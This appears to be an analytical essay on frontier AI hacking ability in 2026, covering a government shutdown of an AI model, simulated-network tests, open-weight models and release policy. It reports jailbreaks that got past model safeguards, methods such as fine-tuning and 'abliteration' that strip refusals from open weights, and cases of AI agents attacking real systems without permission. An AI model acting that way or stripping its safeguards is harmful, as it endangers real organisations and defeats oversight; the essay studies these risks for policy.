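Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at this second skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined the scores of many models on about fifteen hacking tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range: three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both scored close to the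 maximum.

The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The rise may reflect a far better model, but Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and their leader saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary software that nobody has examined for years. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite human researchers,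 though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Mozilla's report does not establish whether the model improved on older ones, because Mozilla did not compare its results with what those models would have found for the same money.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Both matter a lot when there are too few people to check the results.

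The jump in models' ability to exploit flaws affects how long defenders have to respond more than any improvement in finding them. For months before April, defenders could have used older models to search their software for flaws, but many did not. Once an attacker can turn a known flaw into a working exploit more quickly, each day between the release of a fix and its installation becomes more dangerous.

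### The executive order of 2 June

The American government spent the spring arguing about whether to regulate at all. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR calls the order he signed on 2 June a scaled-back version. However, Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May, so little may have changed in the final two weeks.

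Under the order, developers can offer the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA had 60 days to design the scheme. They also had to create classified tests of hacking ability and decide which scores would bring a model into the scheme (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The order told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Latham & Watkins (2026)). It also states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

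The agencies had until 1 August, and Anthropic launched its new models a week after the signing.

### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on Tuesday 9 June, share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it if a user appears to be asking for help with an attack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. It had moved staff from other work to double the number of people building these safeguards.

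Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and Anthropic's main computing supplier, then found a way past some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials learned of their report, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow (IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*).

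Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationalities immediately, so it shut the models down for everyone. A source close to the company said that it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, called the order a misunderstanding and said that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

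On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote again to let certain trusted organisations use Mythos 5. That day OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of government-approved customers (Newsday (2026)). The government did not impose a licence requirement, and OpenAI described the restriction as temporary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not quite the process the company thought best.

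Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after he had imposed them. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to

- look for security risks itself and deal with them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones;
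- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do this or if circumstances changed. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas important to national security, and to set aside computing power for government research. The June order had left such cooperation voluntary, and Anthropic offered it just after losing its main product for more than two weeks.

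### Export law as an emergency brake

No American statute gave an agency the power to recall an unsafe AI model. The Commerce Department instead used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for exports it could previously make freely. The department had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment to stop particular sales to China. The letters take effect immediately and need no public consultation, which made them attractive in an emergency.

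Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff.

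The law firm raises several doubts about this use of the law. The department had previously proposed controls on a model's trained weights, but it had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. Anthropic's customers also never received the weights. They sent requests to a model on computers that Anthropic controlled. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

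The range of people covered was also new. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, whereas the letter applied to every foreigner, including citizens of America's closest allies. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

Export law was also a poor fit for the danger because it sorts users by nationality, and an American criminal could have misused Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. The order removed that risk only because Anthropic could not distinguish users by nationality and had to block everyone.

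### Security, misunderstanding or politics

The government had serious reasons to act. Officials had worried since April that foreign armies and intelligence services would use such models against American networks, and on 30 June the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5, restricted only by safeguards, and Amazon's researchers had got past some of these within about three days of the launch. Anthropic had warned that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. On 12 June officials could not be sure how much dangerous behaviour the Amazon researchers' method could unlock. They could later reverse a shutdown, unlike a successful attack on a power company.

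Anthropic replied that the method had unlocked very little. Before the launch, American and British government testers and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's work, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. The company argued that no developer could launch any model if one narrow bypass were enough to recall it.

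This is a strong argument about the Amazon report, but most of the evidence for it comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing institute agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The department's public explanation was vaguer. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove (2026)). It is hard to see why GPT-5.5 and other models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale throughout if the danger was as serious as the order implied.

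Some critics suspected a political motive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to think the administration was singling it out. The order was also a sharp change for officials who had boasted of removing restrictions on AI. The government did not describe the danger publicly in enough detail for outsiders to check whether it treated all companies alike.

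Other facts count against that suspicion. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had little to gain from harming it. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its model, and they withdrew their order to Anthropic once the company had changed its safeguards. However, OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic had received a legal order with 90 minutes' notice, and by the time officials made that request, the government had an interest in looking even-handed. The public evidence fits a real security scare at least as well as a grudge, and it doesn't rule out a mix of both.

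The government was unusually quick because it decided before it had verified the danger. It acted within three days of the launch, using a power it already claimed to have, and the company put the decision into effect the same evening. Verification took most of the next 18 days. Acting first makes sense when a mistake is easy to correct, and a mistake here was easier to correct than the 40 million injections of 1976. The decision still caused problems for people who had built Fable 5 into their work, and the Glasswing partners that used Mythos 5 to protect their own software lost it for two weeks. European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European AI.

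The lasting change to the product was a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

Blocking requests also makes defence harder, because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. By August leading models were refusing to help many security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 that refused less often. It had just delayed its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level on the company's own scale of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

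### Eight months of tests

AISI's results are the best public measure of how quickly time was running out. For its harder tests, the institute builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can take them over without human help.

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network. A model must complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Within about four weeks, GPT-5.5 had also completed the network. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

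AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weak path for models to find, and its builders followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over the network in every run they completed.

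| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

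An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both models devised and tested their own ideas and built tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

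Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model can reliably beat this network. If its true success rate were 78 per cent, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of such a streak. But AISI had switched off the safeguards that public users face, and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a head start (Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)). A security team would have had about 15 hours in a typical run to notice something odd, although many smaller companies have nobody watching overnight.

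Another evaluator, Irregular, found clearer limits. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra completed 39 per cent of the hard challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release the government had restricted in June, completed 17 per cent. Neither model completed any challenges in the top category.

In June the government had restricted access to models because of what people might do with them, but the models also caused trouble that nobody intended. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during the summer, mostly by basic means, while companies or evaluators were testing their security skills. AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own routine tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations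 without permission, and in October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack (AISI). An export licence does not prevent such accidents, which can happen inside the laboratory before any customer has access.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In April many people feared a flood of attacks. In late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November the head of the NCSC still expected an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

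Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses was new. The attackers had adapted software that security professionals use to test clients' defences, and AI let them work faster, more cheaply and against more targets.

The quiet months are some evidence that the head start and the safeguards worked, or that attackers are slow to change their habits. Officials could also have missed attacks, since nobody has to disclose that a model was used. The later rise suggests that known, unpatched flaws are the more urgent problem, and attackers can exploit those without a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. After the December tests, the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies'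 *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Organisations that take 60 days to fix a critical flaw would have to work hundreds of times faster to meet that deadline.

According to the NCSC, the attackers mostly used the testing software with either illegally resold model access or cheap open models. In AISI's tests, such open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Commerce Department could not have recalled the open models by sending a letter.

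## AI models whose weights have been published and cannot be recalled

In June 2026, Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 within hours because every request went to computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, since anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computer. People began using published image generators in 2022 to make sexual images of real women and of children, so there is some experience of which measures still work after a release. By September 2026, anyone could also download a model that builds complete software exploits on its own.

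### What a developer gives up

A company that offers a model as a service can see what customers ask for, block some requests, ban users and repair its safeguards when somebody finds a way past them. It can also withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

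Model weights are easy to copy, and running a model costs much less than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it.

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this. One way is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new examples. Another is "abliteration", which involves comparing the model's internal activity when it refuses with its activity when it complies, then removing the difference from the weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that thousands of models without their safeguards are available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.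 Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had delayed in July 2025 for extra safety tests.

Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning did so, and standard tests often missed the change. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them.

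A published model can gain abilities after its release. Somebody may find a better way to fine-tune it, connect it to other software or let it work longer on each problem. Tests before release therefore show only the minimum that people will eventually be able to do with the copies.

### Image generators and sexual abuse, 2022 to 2026

On 22 August 2022 the London company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture and runs on a good home computer. OpenAI ran its rival model, DALL-E 2, only on its own machines, where it could refuse requests for nudity. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blacked out sexual images, but users could switch it off by changing a few lines of code.

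The same week that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, researchers at Google published DreamBooth, a way to teach an image generator to depict a particular person or object from three to five photographs. They had developed it for a Google model that the public could not use, but within weeks programmers had adapted it to Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had no chance to test for this use before the release. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the variants targeted women.

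Other users made sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child abuse material online, counted 20,254 AI-made images on a single dark web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 illegal under British law. The charity found 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that Stable Diffusion's training data included child sexual abuse material. The data came from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images, compiled by a German nonprofit. Thiel used software to pick out the links most likely to lead to explicit images, then compared those images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number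 was probably higher, because fingerprints match only images already identified as abuse material.

The nonprofit took the list offline that month, and in August 2024 it published a new version without 2,236 of the links. Thiel had also urged websites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. The company Runway, which had published version 1.5 in October 2022, removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024. By then people had been downloading it for 22 months, and other users soon posted copies on the same site.

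Cleaner training data could improve only later models, and only partly, because a model that has learned what children look like and what adult sexual images look like can combine the two. When Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, many users complained and kept using the older versions.

Laws against publishing fake nude images worked better than attempts to withdraw the models that make them. In October 2023 a Texas schoolboy made fake nude pictures of several girls at his school. The family of one 14-year-old girl spent about nine months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, which it did after a senator's office called. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with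 AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms had until 19 May 2026, 45 months after the release of Stable Diffusion, to set up a complaints process, and they must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil liberties groups object that platforms with so little time to check a complaint will also remove lawful pictures.

Criminal law works best against AI-generated obscene images of children once an offender shares them, partly because someone who never shares them is unlikely to be caught. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of such images. Instagram had reported his account after he sent some to a 15-year-old boy. A judge later dismissed, on constitutional grounds, the charge of possessing the images at home, but let the other charges stand.

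Officials can also act against the businesses that build services on open models. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that digitally "undress" people in photographs, and by the following summer ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked access from California. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Within about two months users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

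Officials and the developer can change what users can make with a hosted model, but nobody can do this for the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have downloaded. In January 2026, people on the platform X used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women and some children so that they appeared undressed. Regulators in several countries intervened, and within weeks X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way.

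Takedown duties help victims because much of the harm comes from the images circulating. A successful attack on a hospital's computers does its harm immediately, and no platform can take it down afterwards. Model size is another reason for caution in applying the image case to frontier AI. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of the American government's review of open models, notes that the models used for these images have far fewer than the 10 billion parameters at which the government's definition of a dual-use model begins. A rule aimed only at the largest models would have missed them.

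### How far open models trail in hacking

AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. In July 2026 it compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, with several American models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated company networks, which require a long series of steps, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

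Other measures give similar figures.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The choice of test can change the result. *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzed 17 tests of various abilities, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may train their models with the public tests in mind, so the shorter lag probably makes open models look better than they are.

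In late July, open models still seemed well short of the ability Mythos Preview had shown in April. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 per cent in British and American government tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. One of the tests checked whether a model could build a complete exploit from a known flaw (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

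Three weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attacks, but the same tricks failed against Claude models.

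Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model and so has a reason to stress the danger of open ones. But Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, whose developers publish the code for a fix before most users receive the update. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once, and updating promptly would not have helped because the update had not yet reached them.

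Open models had therefore reached the April standard for building exploits within about five months. By November they had also caught up with a newer model on simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's new open model matched the restricted model that Anthropic had launched in June. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), Kimi took over a small company network in three of ten attempts, at about $42 per success, and Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. No security team was defending the network. With so few attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the test cannot show which model is better.

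*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous by reducing its ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. In AISI's tests, the model still refused nothing, and the testers did not need to alter it. It might have done even better without the change, but the results hardly suggest that the change made it safe.

Two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's networks, but neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could. The better OpenAI model came out in November 2026, so if open models lag by four to seven months, an open equivalent would appear between March and June 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects today's best closed models to have open equivalents in 2027.

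### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks governments should use this lag to strengthen their defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she replied to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

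Toner's argument depends on the difference between the best model at any time and a fixed level of ability. The best model costs more to train each year, so only a few companies can afford one and governments can watch them. But once one model can do something, such as help a novice attack a power grid, the cost of training another that can do it falls quickly. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

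The time this takes depends on how fast the computing needed for a fixed ability falls:

years = log(total fall) / log(fall per year).

Barnett collected estimates of how fast the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability is falling, and they range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train at first, it would take 100 after a hundredfold fall and one after a ten-thousandfold fall.

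| Fall in computing needed per year | Time until 100 chips are enough | Time until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

In four years, a legislature could pass a law and an agency could put it into effect, but they probably could not do so in 13 months. These estimates range too widely for an official to know which period to plan for.

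The table applies to someone who trains a model from scratch with limited equipment. Attackers do not have to wait that long if a large company trains an equally capable model and publishes it, which has recently taken four to seven months. Limiting chip sales may slow someone who trains a model with limited equipment, but it does nothing about a model that people can already download.

To defend against hacking, Toner suggests using what she calls the adaptation buffer to prepare the operators of power grids and similar systems, build the best models into defensive software, and plan for recovery after a large attack. Short delays before open releases would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts, which would let defenders start earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case the year before in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that controlling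 which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses.

The months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 gave defenders an adaptation buffer, but they used only part of it. Maintainers of open-source software, for example, were known to have fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Toner thinks that having better models than attackers will keep defenders safe only in some cases, though some people argue it always will. The slow repairs support her view, because hospitals, for example, still have to install updates even when defenders have better models.

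She does not claim that adaptation will always be enough. If AI advances very quickly, several new dangers could arrive within a few years, or a new technique could suddenly improve the hacking ability of models that people already have. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

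Barnett, who works at MIRI, is mainly concerned with whether governments that one day decide to halt or slow AI development would still be able to. He lists 15 developments that could prevent them from doing so and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
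| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including longer running time | Training across many small sites; failure of restrictions on research | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate independently | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; a more divided world | Company lobbying; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

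The five ratings of "almost impossible" all concern information. Nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient training method. As methods improve, a model that once needed a huge data centre needs less and less equipment, until inspectors would have to search ordinary homes for it. A new method could have the same effect at once. If people can make an existing model dangerous by running it for longer, governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them.

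Once a company has trained a dangerous model, other governments cannot be sure that it has deleted every copy, because ordinary training stores copies on many chips. If the company or a thief publishes the weights, thousands of people may have them. Some future models might also be able to copy themselves to new computers and resist shutdown. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, but even these measures might fail.

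In his ratings, he assumes that governments would restrain AI through an international agreement that bans training above a certain amount of computing, gathers chips in monitored data centres and restricts research, and that rivals would demand proof that everyone was complying. Governments willing to accept a good deal of cheating would have more options and keep them for longer. He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it to help build a more dangerous one, so his point of no return could come long before any model could cause a catastrophe directly.

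The ratings are one author's judgement, and he gives no probabilities. He admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model is dangerous enough to count. He concludes that governments should act early because they may only recognise a point of no return after passing it. This argument is reasonable for minor precautions such as keeping records of chips, but weaker for restricting research, since the same uncertainty would justify restrictions at almost any time.

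Toner accepts some of the measures Barnett wants, including export controls, when they target the best models rather than a fixed level of ability. But that distinction may not last, because any level of ability that would let an AI escape human control is also fixed, and training a model to reach it would get cheaper every year. Barnett would therefore restrict the research that lowers the cost, while Toner doubts that anyone could keep a fixed ability out of reach for long without intrusive surveillance. The Knight First Amendment Institute adds that even nuclear controls, which could target a scarce material, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

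### The case for publishing weights

Scientists can study an open model in ways that companies with closed models seldom allow. They can examine its internal workings, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments on a version that will not change. Hospitals and governments can run it without sending private data to an outside company. Open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the average price at $6.12 with the open GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with the closed Opus 4.6.

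Publishing a model's weights disperses power. When the American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026, customers abroad had no say, but a model they had downloaded would have kept working. Because no one can shut off downloaded copies, a dangerous model cannot be recalled either, so a government that wants this independence has to accept that risk.

Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. The researcher Papadatos replies in the same article that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can. Both may be right, because large software companies can use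 the models quickly, while organisations without security staff gain little from them.

A more unusual defence of openness accepts that it may lead to many deaths. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, estimates that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The essay puts COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million and the increase in the chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 per cent would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so an average of 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 per cent or a deadlier disease.

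The essay nevertheless concludes that such releases would probably do more good than harm, because they would alert the public to the danger and help independent researchers make AI safer. This follows only if the later danger is enormous, and the author puts the chance of AI taking control from humans at roughly 30 per cent. The author would not campaign for such releases, and would probably oppose releasing the weights of models that could speed up AI research by about 50 per cent or spread without human help.

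One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could get most of the research benefit by publishing only small models. The author agreed that the benefit was uncertain. It would also shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to their closed models.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration warns that restricting the publication of model weights could drive researchers and investment to other countries, and that American courts might treat publication as protected speech. Foreign developers could also keep publishing weights. In 2024, the agency recommended that the government monitor open models and prepare to respond, rather than restrict them immediately.

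### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers continue to publish most models but restrict access to the more dangerous ones. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment with the model on a controlled computer without receiving the weights. Developers might never publish the most dangerous models.

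A developer that shares a model's weights only with approved users can lose control of them if one user is careless or dishonest. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights on an internet forum. Developers can avoid this by letting researchers use a model without giving them the weights, although this rules out some kinds of research.

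Developers could also try to remove dangerous knowledge before publishing a model's weights. The essay on biological weapons suggests leaving certain virology papers out of the training data, which might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. Someone could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on the same papers, but that takes effort and might not work as well. Methods for making weights resistant to tampering are still experimental.

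A tiered system needs a common threshold, and there is none. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous others could make it, and concluded that the model added little to the danger from existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing powerful models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web, and American rules would not bind Chinese developers in any case.

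Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a modest form of staged release. It gave the company time to strengthen its safeguards, but Anthropic's researchers later got past them easily. Defenders also gained two weeks, but many organisations take longer than that to install software fixes.

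## What can be prepared before a danger is known

Z.ai gave two weeks' notice before it published GLM-5.3. In two weeks, a hospital can install an existing fix and a regulator can use a power it already has, but neither has time to create anything new. Part of any quick response must therefore exist before people know what the danger will be. People disagree about how much of that early preparation is possible and how much is wise.

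### Anticipation and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued against most such preparation in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He used "anticipation" to mean predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, and "resilience" to mean the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear. A society that relies on anticipation lets nobody try anything new until somebody can guarantee it against error. Wildavsky thought this made people less safe, because the same technologies tend to bring both new dangers and new protection. One of his examples was jogging, which raises the risk of sudden death during the run but lowers it overall.

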